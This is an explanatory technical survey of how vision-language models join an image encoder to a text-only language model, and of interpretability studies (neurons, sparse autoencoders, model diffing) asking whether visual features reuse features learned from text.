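# How a text-only language model learns to use images, and what happens to the features it learned from text

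## How an image encoder is attached to a language model, and how the result is examined

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers build many of these models by joining an existing language model trained only on text, such as Meta's LLaMA, to an existing image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of vectors. They put a small network called the projector between the two and train the combination on pictures with captions, questions and answers. The language model inside the combination is called the language backbone, and the same model before any training with images is called the base model.

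Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) note in *LATENTLENS* that a single linear map can be enough for the projector, even when the language model is frozen, meaning that its weights do not change during training. Researchers have looked inside such models to find out why a network built for text can describe photographs after so little adjustment. Text training has already given the network internal representations of dogs, colours and positions. The network might use these same representations for images, or visual training might change them or add new ones.

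### From pixels to visual tokens

The image encoder is usually a vision transformer. It cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, adds a code for the patch's position, and passes all the vectors through layers in which every patch can draw on every other. The output is one vector per patch:

$$V = f_V(x) = [v_1, \dots, v_N].$$

The image encoder often comes from CLIP, a system trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors.

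The encoder's vectors generally have the wrong width for the language backbone. The projector $P$ converts them one at a time, $\tilde v_i = P(v_i)$, and the results are the visual tokens. In the original LLaVA, the model that *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced and that many later projects copied, $P$ was a single matrix. Cocchi, Moratelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-MORE*, use a network of two layers instead:

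$$P(v) = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 v + b_1) + b_2.$$

The model card of *MoDA*, a derivative of LLaVA-MORE, specifies GELU, a smooth nonlinear function, for the projector. A visual token has the same width as a word embedding, the vector that the language model looks up for each piece of text. It can lie anywhere in the embedding space and need not equal any word's embedding.

The version of LLaVA-MORE that recurs in the interpretability work pairs the encoder CLIP ViT-L/14-336 with the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B. The encoder divides an image of 336 × 336 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. (*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) reports 575 visual tokens for the same model, a difference too small to matter.) The encoder turns each patch into 1,024 numbers, and the projector converts these into 4,096, the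 width of the language model. One photograph therefore enters the language model as 576 rows of 4,096 numbers, about 2.4 million in total, while a short question adds a few dozen rows at most. The projector has roughly 21 million weights, about a quarter of one per cent of the language model's eight billion.

The number of visual tokens per image differs from model to model. PaliGemma, a three-billion-parameter model from Google, uses 256 for an image 224 pixels wide and 4,096 for one 896 pixels wide. Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024, *PaliGemma*) kept a linear projector because more complicated ones brought no clear advantage.

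The last step is to place the visual tokens in a row with the embeddings $t_1, \dots, t_M$ of the text:

$$X = [\tilde v_1, \dots, \tilde v_N,\; t_1, \dots, t_M].$$

From here on the backbone processes both kinds of vector with the same weights. A system prompt, a short standing instruction, often comes before the image, as *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) describes. During training, the original LLaVA randomly placed the image before or after the first question.

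### The two training stages

Training on the LLaVA pattern has two stages. The first trains only the projector, using pictures with short captions, and keeps the encoder and language backbone frozen. Cocchi and colleagues made one pass through 558,000 such pairs. The second stage trains the projector and backbone together, using instructions and questions about images with full answers, while the encoder stays frozen. For the original LLaVA, the researchers collected 158,000 such samples from language models that never received the pictures. The models wrote conversations, descriptions and reasoning problems from captions and the coordinates of boxes around objects.

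Both stages use the ordinary objective of language modelling, which is to predict the next token. The loss counts only the tokens of the answer (in the first stage, the caption):

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in \text{answer}} \log p\,(x_i \mid X_{\text{image}}, X_{\text{question}}, x_{<i}).$$

This loss does not specify what a visual token should look like. In the first stage, the error signal passes back through the frozen backbone and adjusts the projector so that its outputs make the correct captions more probable. Those outputs could resemble the embedding of "dog" or be unlike the embedding of any word, as long as the backbone's later layers turn them into the same caption. Researchers therefore have to measure which of these happens.

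Splitting training into stages also helps trace the model's behavior to its cause. After the first stage, the backbone still has the base model's weights, so it processes images using only what it learned from text. Any change to the backbone must come from the second stage. The separation is less clean in other models. Beyer and colleagues froze nothing in PaliGemma's main multimodal stage, which used a billion examples. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) examined models including LLaVA-OneVision, whose image encoder is trained along with the rest of the model.

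### Why text can read the image but not the reverse

A transformer exchanges information between positions only in its attention layers. At each position an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the position's query with the keys of other positions, and it uses the resulting weights to average their values:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M\right)V, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & j \le i \\ -\infty & j > i. \end{cases}$$

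Here $d_h$ is the width of the head's queries and keys, and $M$ is the causal mask. An entry of minus infinity in $M$ becomes a weight of zero after the softmax, so position $i$ receives nothing from later positions. Language models need the mask during training because they could otherwise use the next word to predict that same word.

Suppose the image occupies positions 1 to 576 and the question starts at 577. A word at position 580 can draw on all 576 visual tokens. The visual token at position 300 can draw on the 299 before it but not on the question, so its vector at every layer is the same whatever the user asks. Liu and colleagues describe this as one-way querying, and point out that the model can compute the image's keys and values once and store them for every later word. An answer that depends on both picture and question has to be computed at the text positions. If text comes before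 the image, however, the visual tokens can draw on it.

The causal mask also treats patches unequally. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) explains that a picture has no natural reading order, but its patches enter row by row, so the top-left patch can attend to no other patch and the bottom-right patch can attend to all the others. Some designs relax this rule. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 allows attention in both directions within an image and keeps the causal mask elsewhere. Its visual tokens therefore still cannot attend to a question that follows the image.

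PaliGemma is an exception because Beyer and colleagues applied the causal mask only to the answer, leaving the image and prompt unmasked so that visual tokens could attend to the prompt that follows them. A visual token in PaliGemma's middle layers may therefore already contain information about the question, so a result about LLaVA's visual tokens does not automatically carry over to PaliGemma.

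### The residual stream, features and sparse autoencoders

Most of the experiments examine the residual stream, a running vector that the model keeps at each position. For a word it starts as the embedding, and for a patch it starts as the projector's output. Each layer reads from it and adds its result back:

$$x_i^{(\ell+1)} = x_i^{(\ell)} + \text{attention}_i^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}_i^{(\ell)}.$$

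The attention term brings in information from other positions, and the MLP term, from a small feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues gave this description its standard form in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They also observed that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Single coordinates of the residual stream therefore have no special status, so researchers look for meaning in directions. A feature is a direction that stands for a recognisable property, such as "this is about a dog" or "this text is French". How far a vector extends along that direction shows how strongly the property is present.

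A model seems to use many more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. In 4,096 dimensions, only 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular, but far more can be nearly perpendicular, because two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in magnitude. If few features are active at a time, these small overlaps cause little interference. However, the vector is hard to interpret because each coordinate mixes many unrelated properties.

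A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a separate, small network that researchers train on stored residual-stream vectors from one layer. An encoder turns a vector $x$ of width $D$ into $F$ feature activations, with $F$ larger than $D$:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum, in which each activation multiplies one column $v_f$ of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$:

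$$\hat x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{f=1}^{F} h_f(x)\, v_f.$$

The loss rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises activity:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{f=1}^{F} |h_f(x)|.$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ detects one feature. The matching column $v_f$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's decoder direction, the vector that the SAE adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active. A common variant, the Top-K SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations. LLaMA-Scope, a public set of SAEs for LLaMA-3.1-8B, has a dictionary of about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. With $k = 50$, the setting in the LLaVA-MORE studies, the SAE reconstructs each vector of 4,096 numbers from at most 50 features. To interpret a feature, researchers collect the inputs on which it is most active and look for what they have in common.

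The usual score for an SAE is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the original vectors. A score of zero means perfect reconstruction, while a score of one is no better than always outputting the average vector. A low FVU does not mean the SAE fully describes the model. Naghashyar and colleagues caution that SAEs are an incomplete decomposition and that the interpretability of their features can vary between training runs.

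The logit lens needs no training. It multiplies a residual-stream vector from any layer by the unembedding matrix, which normally turns the final layer's vector into a score for every vocabulary item. It then lists the items with the highest scores.

### Three possible outcomes and their signatures

If a base model has a feature that is active on the word "dog", the model may use the same feature for a photograph of a dog once an image encoder is attached. In that case, an SAE trained only on text should reconstruct the vectors at the dog's patches with low error, and the "dog" feature should be among the active ones. The test requires both results, because a good reconstruction from fifty features unrelated to the picture would show only that the SAE's dictionary is flexible.

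Alternatively, visual training may turn an existing feature to serve vision. Detecting this requires two dictionaries, one for the base model and one for the trained model, and a way to pair up their entries. The comparison goes by the name of model diffing. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, start from the SAE of the base model and continue its training on activations from the vision-language model, so that entry number $f$ should mean the same thing in both. They then compute

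$$c_f = \cos\!\left(v_f^{\text{base}}, v_f^{\text{trained}}\right).$$

A value near 1 means that the feature still points in nearly the same direction. A value of 0.9 corresponds to a turn of 26 degrees, and 0.5 to a turn of 60. A rotated feature has a low $c_f$, but the closest entry in the base dictionary is still the one with the same number. Batra and colleagues also compare when the feature is active before and after, because a feature that turns may keep its role or begin to respond to different inputs.

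An emergent feature would have no close match anywhere in the base dictionary. To look for one, Batra and colleagues compare each decoder direction of the trained model with all the base directions at that layer and record the highest cosine. This also guards against mistaking a feature that only moved to another index for one that changed, since a moved feature would have a low $c_f$ but a near-perfect match elsewhere. The distinction between rotated and emergent features still depends partly on thresholds, because a dictionary that starts from the old one has no empty rows for new features. A new direction has to replace an old entry, and it then looks like an entry that has rotated very far.

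High reconstruction error on visual tokens is not enough to distinguish these cases. An SAE trained on text was not trained on the projector's outputs, and it can fail on them even when the backbone's own features are intact. This can happen even in a model that has been through only the first training stage, where the backbone cannot have changed, because the projector's outputs may lie along directions that text hardly uses. Partly for this reason, Naghashyar et al. and Batra et al. compare dictionaries fitted to the text positions of LLaVA-MORE, where the old and new entries stay aligned well enough to pair.

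Cosines and activations also don't show whether the model uses a feature. Experimenters test this by ablation, which means removing the feature's direction from the residual stream while the model runs and recording which answers change.

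## What a language model can do with images before its own weights change

Early evidence on what text training alone provides came from systems in which the language model's weights stayed fixed. In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) attached an image encoder to a frozen language model with seven billion parameters and named the system Frozen.

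The language model had been trained on C4, a public collection of web text. The encoder, a convolutional network called NF-ResNet-50, started from random weights. It converted each picture into one vector, which a linear map then turned into two visual tokens. Two tokens worked better than one or four. Training used about three million captioned pictures from the Conceptual Captions dataset. As in the first stage of LLaVA, the error signal passed back through the language model without changing it, but here it adjusted the encoder as well as the linear map.

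The main test was VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. Frozen had learned only to write captions, and the researchers gave it either no worked examples before the test question or a few, each consisting of an image, a question and an answer. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | No examples | One example | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.5 | 35.7 | 38.2 |
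| Blind version, trained on blacked-out images | 26.2 | 33.5 | 33.3 |
| Language model also trained on the captions | 24.0 | 28.2 | 29.2 |
| Whole system trained from scratch on the captions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The blind version could learn the style of the task but nothing about the pictures, and it still came within 3.3 points of Frozen when neither had examples and within 4.9 points when both had four. Most of Frozen's score therefore reflects good guessing from the question alone. The transformer in the last row, which had seen only captions, could not answer questions at all, so Frozen's ability to answer them came from its text pretraining.

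A second test, OKVQA, contains questions that need outside knowledge. Conceptual Captions has general words such as "person" in place of proper names, so any knowledge of named people and things had to come from the language model. In one selected example, the researchers showed Frozen a picture of an airplane and asked who had invented it, and its answer was the Wright brothers. Accuracy was low, at 5.9% without examples and 12.6% with four. A version with a language model of 400 million parameters reached 4.0% and 6.6%, which suggests that the larger model's knowledge helped.

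Frozen also had a weak ability to pick up new names for objects. The researchers labelled two kinds of object with nonsense words such as "dax" and "blicket", showed Frozen five pictures of each, and asked it to name the object in a new picture. It was right 58.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With five kinds of object, it did no better than chance.

### A single matrix between two frozen networks

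Frozen trained its encoder through the language model, so the encoder could have adapted to that model's peculiarities. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, ruled this out by freezing the encoder too. Their method, LiMBeR, trains only one linear layer between an existing image encoder and GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. For one of the encoders they used, this layer has about four million weights. A linear layer can only rotate, stretch and combine the encoder's directions, so any more complicated recoding has to happen inside the language model.

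Merullo and colleagues chose three image encoders trained with different amounts of language. CLIP had learned from full captions. An NF-ResNet-50 had learned to sort pictures into the classes of ImageNet, whose labels come from WordNet, a hierarchy of English words. BEIT had learned only to predict hidden parts of pictures, without any words or labels. As controls, they used encoders with random weights and a copy of BEIT further trained to classify images. They also trained their own version of MAGMA, which combines the same CLIP encoder with GPT-J but trains the encoder and some small layers added inside the language model.

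The caption scores below are CIDEr-D, which is higher when a caption shares informative words with human captions. NoCaps and COCO are sets of captioned photographs. The last column covers pictures of 50 kinds of animals, and a caption counts as correct if it contains the animal's name.

| Image encoder | Language in its training | NoCaps | COCO | Animal named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF-ResNet-50, random weights | none | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.4% |
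| BEIT | none | 18.9 | 22.3 | 13% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | class labels | 28.5 | 36.2 | 43% |
| BEIT with classification training | class labels | 45.3 | 51.0 | – |
| CLIP | full captions | 43.9 | 54.9 | 59% |
| MAGMA (CLIP, more parts trained) | full captions | 38.7 | 47.5 | – |

Even BEIT did far better than a random encoder, so some of what a network learns from pictures alone can reach a text-only model through one matrix. That information is coarse, and BEIT's captions often named the wrong animal, though it tended to be one that resembled the right one. On a scale of closeness in WordNet, the mistaken animals scored about 0.8 for all three trained encoders. Part of that score reflects the fact that any two mammals are fairly close in WordNet, so Merullo and colleagues also compared lists of properties such as "claws", "stripes" and "jungle". BEIT's mistaken animals shared 62% of these properties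 with the real ones, compared with 68% for NF-ResNet-50 and 59% for CLIP.

BEIT may have led to so few correct names because the encoder did not separate a squirrel from a rabbit, or because it separated them in a form that the linear layer could not pass on. To find out which, the researchers trained linear classifiers directly on the encoders' outputs. The classifiers did worse on fine-grained categories with BEIT's outputs than with those of the other two encoders, so much of the loss occurred in the encoder.

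The language model could use little of this information to answer questions. With four examples, GPT-J scored 37.0% on VQAv2 without an image. It scored 40.3% with CLIP and 39.2% with NF-ResNet-50, but only 31.7% with BEIT, which is lower than its score without an image. Captions can also make a model seem to perceive more than it does. Merullo and colleagues point out that a model which recognises a beach may mention a sandcastle just because the two often occur together in text.

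### Neurons that write words

LiMBeR showed that image content reaches the language model, but not where in the model it becomes language. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of the BEIT version, which connects an image encoder trained without text to a language model trained without images. They compare this setup to a question William Molyneux put to John Locke in 1688, whether a person born blind who gained sight would recognise by eye the objects they knew by touch.

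The linear layer might have done the translation by mapping each patch close to the embedding of a fitting word. To test this, Schwettmann and colleagues took the visual tokens of 1,000 pictures, listed the five nearest words in GPT-J's vocabulary for each, and did the same for random vectors. They rated the words against the pictures with CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well a text fits an image. The words for visual tokens scored 19.17, about the same as those for random vectors (19.22) and well below nouns from human captions (27.89). For a picture of a snowboarder, the nearest words to one patch were "nav", "GY", "+++", "done" and "Sets".

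If the visual tokens do not resemble fitting words when they enter, later layers must do the translating. The researchers looked for it in the MLPs, where GPT-J has 16,384 neurons in each of 28 layers. For every picture they took the first noun $c$ of the generated caption and gave each neuron $k$ a score at each image patch:

$$g_{k,c} = Z_k \, \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z_k}.$$

Here $Z_k$ is the input to the neuron's nonlinear function, and $y_c$ is the model's score for the noun. The derivative measures how much this score would change if $Z_k$ changed slightly. Multiplying the derivative by $Z_k$ gives a rough estimate of how much the score would fall if $Z_k$ were zero.

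An active neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. To find out what the high-scoring neurons contribute, Schwettmann and colleagues applied the logit lens to each neuron's vector and read off the ten words it promotes most. Neuron 2019 in layer 14, for example, promotes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". GPT-J's weights never changed, so this neuron already promoted words about horses before anyone attached an image encoder.

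About half of the high-scoring neurons gave mostly real words. Their words fitted the pictures nearly as well as the model's own captions did, with a CLIPScore of 23.43 against 23.62. Words from neurons paired with the wrong pictures scored 21.74. Most of the top neurons were in layers 5 to 10. Across 12 kinds of object, the regions of the picture where these neurons were most active matched the object's outline better than those of random neurons from the same layers. In a separate test on ten ImageNet classes, neurons were more active on pictures of their own class than on the others.

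Ablation then tested whether the model relies on these neurons. Removing the 6,400 highest-scoring ones cut the probability of the noun by 80% on average, while removing 6,400 random neurons from the same layers hardly changed it. A large drop is partly to be expected, because the score selects neurons for their estimated effect on that same noun. The 6,400 neurons are also far more than one would expect for a single concept, though they make up only 1.4% of the total. The fit between words and pictures is better evidence that the neurons carry meaning, but some neurons scored highly for many unrelated pictures and promoted only fragments such as "lihood" and "/**".

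Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, applied the scoring method of Schwettmann and colleagues to MiniGPT-4, a vision-language model built here on LLaMA-2. When they added noise to the neurons it selected for an object, the captions no longer mentioned the object, but they lost other content too. The caption for a picture of a bear became a long row of the letter R. Their own method, which did less damage, erases the object from the picture, looks for neurons whose activation changes, and then applies a similar gradient test. It selected neurons mostly in the middle and later layers, whereas Schwettmann and colleagues' method selected earlier ones in the same model. Where the translation seems to take place therefore depends partly on the scoring method.

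### Separate regions, shared weights

In *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, Shukor and Cord (2024) found that visual tokens and words have dissimilar vectors inside a language model, even if neurons from text training respond to pictures. They trained small connecting modules to feed images, video and sound into frozen language models, mainly Vicuna-7B, and compared the vectors at every layer.

The vectors for text tokens all point in roughly the same direction, forming a narrow cone. The vectors for visual tokens form a different cone. Shukor and Cord averaged each example's visual tokens into one vector and its text tokens into another, and found that the cosine between the two was only about 0.1 in the residual stream. Visual tokens also had longer vectors than text tokens, at least in the early layers, and their vectors changed much less from one layer to the next.

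Yet both kinds of input seemed to rely on many of the same weights. To measure this, the researchers used a pruning method called Wanda, which rates each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of the input it receives:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \, \lVert X_j \rVert_2 .$$

They computed these ratings on a few hundred examples from each dataset, kept the top 50% or 70% of the weights, and treated those weights as the part of the model that the dataset uses. They then measured the overlap between two datasets by dividing the number of weights kept for both by the number kept for at least one. The overlap was 0.69 between two sets of image questions, 0.67 between image questions and sound captions, and 0.65 between image questions and plain text.

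Two random selections that each keep a fraction $p$ of the weights have an expected overlap of $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.33 when $p$ is 50% and 0.54 when it is 70%. Chance therefore accounts for part of the measured overlap, but not all of it. The rating also includes the size of each weight, which is the same for every input and so makes the selections more similar.

Exchanging the selections between tasks is a more convincing test. Shukor and Cord removed the 30% of weights that mattered least for one task and ran the model on another. Captioning lost only about one CIDEr point when the selection came from a set of image questions. Selections based on plain text also worked for images, with a small loss that varied between language models. Shukor and Cord also tried keeping only the weights that all the tasks had in common, about half of the model. This worked much better than keeping random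 weights or the largest ones, so weight size alone does not explain the result.

A made-up example shows how vectors can point in such different directions and still drive the same weights. Let $a$, $b$ and $d$ be perpendicular directions of length one, with

$$x_{\text{image}} = 10a + 3d, \qquad x_{\text{text}} = 10b + 3d.$$

The large parts $10a$ and $10b$ mark the vectors as image and text, and the small part $3d$ stands for "dog". The cosine between the vectors is $9/109$, or about 0.08, close to what Shukor and Cord measured. A neuron that reads direction $d$ still receives 3 from each vector. Two vectors can therefore share a feature even when the cosine between them is low.

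Their measurements inside the layers are consistent with this. Each layer first rescales its input, which brings image and text vectors to similar lengths, and then adds a fairly small update to the residual stream. In Vicuna, the cosine similarity between image and text attention outputs was 0.45 before they were added to the residual stream. In a version of LLaVA-1.5 with a frozen backbone, it was 0.58, compared with 0.15 in the residual stream. The image and text updates are more alike than the vectors they modify, but because the updates are small, the two cones stay apart.

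Overlap in weights is weaker evidence than overlap in features. Each weight contributes to many features, so two inputs could use the same weights and activate different features. Shukor and Cord also acknowledge that a few weights may serve only one kind of input.

### Which text prepares a model for images

Shukor and Cord attribute the ability to handle images mainly to the transformer architecture, but architecture alone cannot be enough, since Frozen scored zero when its language model had no text training. To find out what the text contributes, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, trained their own language models on different kinds of text, attached an image encoder to each in the same way, and compared the results. The study included more than 100 such experiments and used 500,000 GPU hours.

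The language models ranged from 340 million to 13 billion parameters, and most experiments used a three-billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens of text. The researchers first trained a projector on one million captioned images, with the encoder and language model frozen. They then fine-tuned on 3.5 million instructions, two million of which included images. The language models' weights had therefore changed before the final scores were measured. Since the later training was the same every time, differences between the scores can still be traced to the text.

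Han and colleagues tested each model on 16 sets of questions in four groups:

- General questions, such as what a picture shows.
- Knowledge questions, which include science and mathematics problems with diagrams.
- Questions that require reading text and charts.
- Vision-centric questions, such as counting objects or judging which of two things is closer.

They argue that text training gives a model two separate abilities that help with images. The perception prior helps it take in what a picture contains, and the reasoning prior helps it draw conclusions from that. ("Prior" here means an ability that is present before any training with images.)

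The first argument for separating perception tasks from reasoning tasks rests on correlations across 105 models of three billion parameters. Models that did well on general questions also tended to do well at reading text and charts, with a rank correlation of 0.37. Knowledge and vision-centric scores had a correlation of 0.33. Correlations between scores from different pairs were very weak or slightly negative. Even the two higher correlations are modest, and Han and colleagues call the separation a simplification.

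They also found that the two abilities came from different kinds of text. When each model learned from a single kind, those trained on general web pages did best on general questions and on reading text and charts. Their advantage was largest for recognising small and medium-sized objects, perhaps because such varied text mentions many minor details of scenes. The models that did best on vision-centric questions had learned from code, mathematics or academic writing, or from text about art or food, which contains a lot of visual description.

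To separate reasoning from description, the researchers had a language model label passages from a pool of 300 billion tokens. They then varied the share of each type while keeping the total at 30 billion tokens. Scores rose with the share of reasoning text until it reached 75% of the mixture. Text about how things look helped only in small amounts. In a wider search, the best mixture had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description, with an average score of 32.7%, while the worst scored 30.7%. Every experiment used the same random seed, so it is hard to tell how much of a small difference like this is due to chance.

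To examine what the image side contributes, Han and colleagues replaced their usual encoder with DINOv2 and MAE in turn. More reasoning text improved the reasoning-heavy scores in much the same way with all three encoders, but the perception scores followed no common pattern. They also removed image instructions from the fine-tuning data. Removing perception instructions hurt the perception-heavy scores most, while removing reasoning instructions had little effect. This fits the claim that perception depends more on later training with images, but the comparison is uneven because the data contained 1.8 million perception examples and only 0.6 million reasoning examples.

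The largest test used two seven-billion-parameter models, each trained on a trillion tokens. One learned from a mixture chosen for language tasks, which was 33% reasoning text, and the other from a balanced mixture, which was 52% reasoning text.

| Text mixture | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for language | 46.9 | 28.4 | 21.5 | 46.3 | 37.3 |
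| Balanced | 49.6 | 29.0 | 23.6 | 46.6 | 38.6 |

The balanced model scored higher in every group and was also slightly better at language tasks. According to the theory, extra reasoning text should mainly help with knowledge and vision-centric questions, but those scores rose by only 0.7 and 0.3 points, while the two perception-heavy groups gained 2.7 and 2.1. At this scale, the balanced mixture may simply have produced a better language model overall. The result supports the claim that the choice of text affects later performance on images, but it does not support a clean division between two priors.

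Some of the reasoning scores may also have little to do with vision, since a model can evidently learn to answer some questions about pictures from the wording. In another experiment, Han and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on the questions and answers without the pictures, then trained them as usual. This raised the overall score of both large models by about 0.9 points. Knowledge questions gained the most, about two points, while scores for reading text and charts fell.

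When the researchers asked for explanations as well as answers, models trained on more code wrote much longer explanations. Another language model judged 4.5% of the explanations logically sound when the training text contained no code reasoning, and 9.5% when it contained only code reasoning.

Han and colleagues compared text-only language models with a separate vision model. They gave captions to each language model and the matching pictures to the vision model, then found each item's 20 nearest neighbours within each model. The more these neighbours overlap, the more similarly the two models organise the world. The overlap generally grew as the share of reasoning text in the language model's training data rose to 75%, but fell when the model was trained on reasoning text alone. The researchers suggest that a model trained only on reasoning text lacks the vocabulary to connect its abstract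 structure with visible things.

### Whether the visual features were already there

In these systems, the image encoder extracts much of the visual information, and the language model supplies names, grammar and facts such as who invented the airplane. In the LiMBeR experiments, classification training raised BEIT's NoCaps score from 18.9 to 45.3, although GPT-J was the same in both cases. GPT-J already had the words for squirrels and rabbits, but it lacked an encoder that told the animals apart. The results therefore don't support the conclusion that a text-only model already has visual features and needs only a connection to a camera.

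For that, the language model only needs features that lead to the right words. A direction that stands for "squirrel" in text would be enough, even if it held no information about how squirrels look. The neighbour comparison by Han and colleagues suggests that the features may hold more than this, since it finds some agreement between text and images in how things relate to each other. But it doesn't show whether a model uses this shared structure when it processes a picture.

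Training also searches for any inputs that produce the right captions, so the projector, or the whole encoder in Frozen, might exploit input directions that never occur in ordinary text. LiMBeR limits this possibility because one matrix has to work for every image, including new ones, but it doesn't rule it out. The visual tokens that Schwettmann and colleagues examined were no closer to words that fit the image than random vectors were, so the early layers of GPT-J were handling inputs quite unlike normal text.

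If the backbone already had all the features it needed, training it on images should add little. Developers now usually train it, as in the second stage of LLaVA, but the early comparisons are mixed. In Frozen, training the backbone on captions lowered the question-answering score from 29.5% to 24.0%. MAGMA, which trains more parts, did worse than the CLIP version of LiMBeR at captioning but slightly better at answering questions with four examples (41.5% against 40.3%). Shukor and Cord found that image and text vectors were more similar in LLaVA-1.5 when the backbone was trained than when it was frozen, and that across several versions, those with more similar vectors tended to have higher benchmark scores.

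A higher score after training also would not prove that new visual features had formed. When Tsimpoukelli and colleagues added VQAv2's training questions, accuracy rose from 29.5% to 48.4%, while the blind version's accuracy rose from 26.2% to 39.1%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore didn't require images, probably because the model had learned what kind of answer counts as correct on the test. Oscar, a system built and trained for such tasks, reached 73.8%, but it differs from Frozen in too many ways to show what the frozen backbone lacked.

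Scores alone cannot show which internal features a model uses, because different features can produce the same answer. The neuron experiments are more informative, since they identify neurons in the base model that respond to an object and make the model more likely to output its name. But they don't show whether the same neurons are active when the model reads about the object. Finding that out requires comparing the model's internal states on pictures and on text, which later researchers did with sparse autoencoders and LatentLens.

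## Reading visual tokens with a feature dictionary learned from text

Researchers can compare a model's internal states on pictures and on text by running its visual tokens through an SAE trained only on text. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, did this at every layer of a small vision-language model. They connected the image encoder CLIP ViT-L/14 to Gemma-2-2B-it, Google's instruction-tuned language model with about two billion parameters and 26 layers. The projector was a single linear map, and each image became 256 visual tokens. They followed the two training stages of LLaVA, using 595,000 captioned pictures and then 665,000 instructions, but trained only the projector in both stages.

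The frozen backbone is what makes the SAEs usable as probes. An SAE describes only the model that supplied its training data. If visual training changes that model, its features may turn or take on new roles, and a poor reconstruction could then reflect either those changes or something unusual about the visual token. With a frozen backbone, the features that the SAE learned from text are still the ones the model has. (Researchers who study fine-tuned backbones retrain the SAE for this reason.)

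The SAEs came from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection that covers every layer of the model and was trained on billions of tokens of text and no images. Venhoff and colleagues call the SAEs perfectly aligned with their language model. This is slightly too strong, because the SAEs were trained on the version of the model without instruction training. The difference is probably small. Lieberum and colleagues tested such SAEs on the instruction-trained version of a larger Gemma model. Replacing that model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions harmed its predictions only slightly more than using reconstructions from SAEs made for that version.

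Gemma Scope SAEs use an activation function called JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & z > \theta \\ 0 & z \le \theta. \end{cases}$$

A Top-K SAE allows at most $k$ active features per vector, whereas here the number can vary. The number of active features therefore provides information about the input.

### Three measures and a text baseline

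Venhoff and colleagues measured how accurately the SAE at layer $\ell$ rebuilds the $N$ visual tokens:

$$E_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert x_i^{(\ell)} - \hat x_i^{(\ell)} \right\rVert_2^2 .$$

They also measured the average share of the dictionary's $F$ features that are active on a visual token:

$$S_\ell = \frac{1}{F}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert h^{(\ell)}(x_i^{(\ell)}) \right\rVert_0 ,$$

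where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the entries that are not zero. Text typically activates a very small share. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, for example, a share of 0.0048 is about 79 features. If an SAE needs many more features for a visual token and still rebuilds it badly, the token does not fit the dictionary.

Neither number shows whether the active features have anything to do with the picture. For that, the researchers used the short descriptions that exist for the dictionary's features. They first discarded features that were active on more than 5% of the images or more than 0.5% of the text behind the descriptions, because such common features are hard to interpret. From the rest, they took the three with the highest activation on any visual token of an image $I$ and asked GPT-4o whether at least one description strongly matched something in the picture. If $m_\ell(I)$ is 1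 for a yes and 0 for a no, the match rate over a set of images $D$ is

$$R_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{I \in D} m_\ell(I).$$

For comparison, every example also had a text-only version. It began with "Consider the following information:", followed by the correct answer and then the question, so the language model received the relevant visual facts in words. The first two measures used 5,000 examples and the match rate used 1,000.

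All three measures converged at around layer 18 of 26. In earlier layers, the SAEs reconstructed visual tokens poorly and used too many features, and the descriptions of the strongest features rarely matched the image. The reconstruction error and the share of active features then fell, while the match rate rose steeply.

The match rate is the most direct evidence that features learned from text come to represent the picture. This evidence would be stronger with a control in which GPT-4o compared the descriptions with the wrong image, since Schwettmann and colleagues found that even words from mismatched neurons scored fairly high. But lenient judging would raise the rate at every layer, so it cannot alone explain the steep rise across layers.

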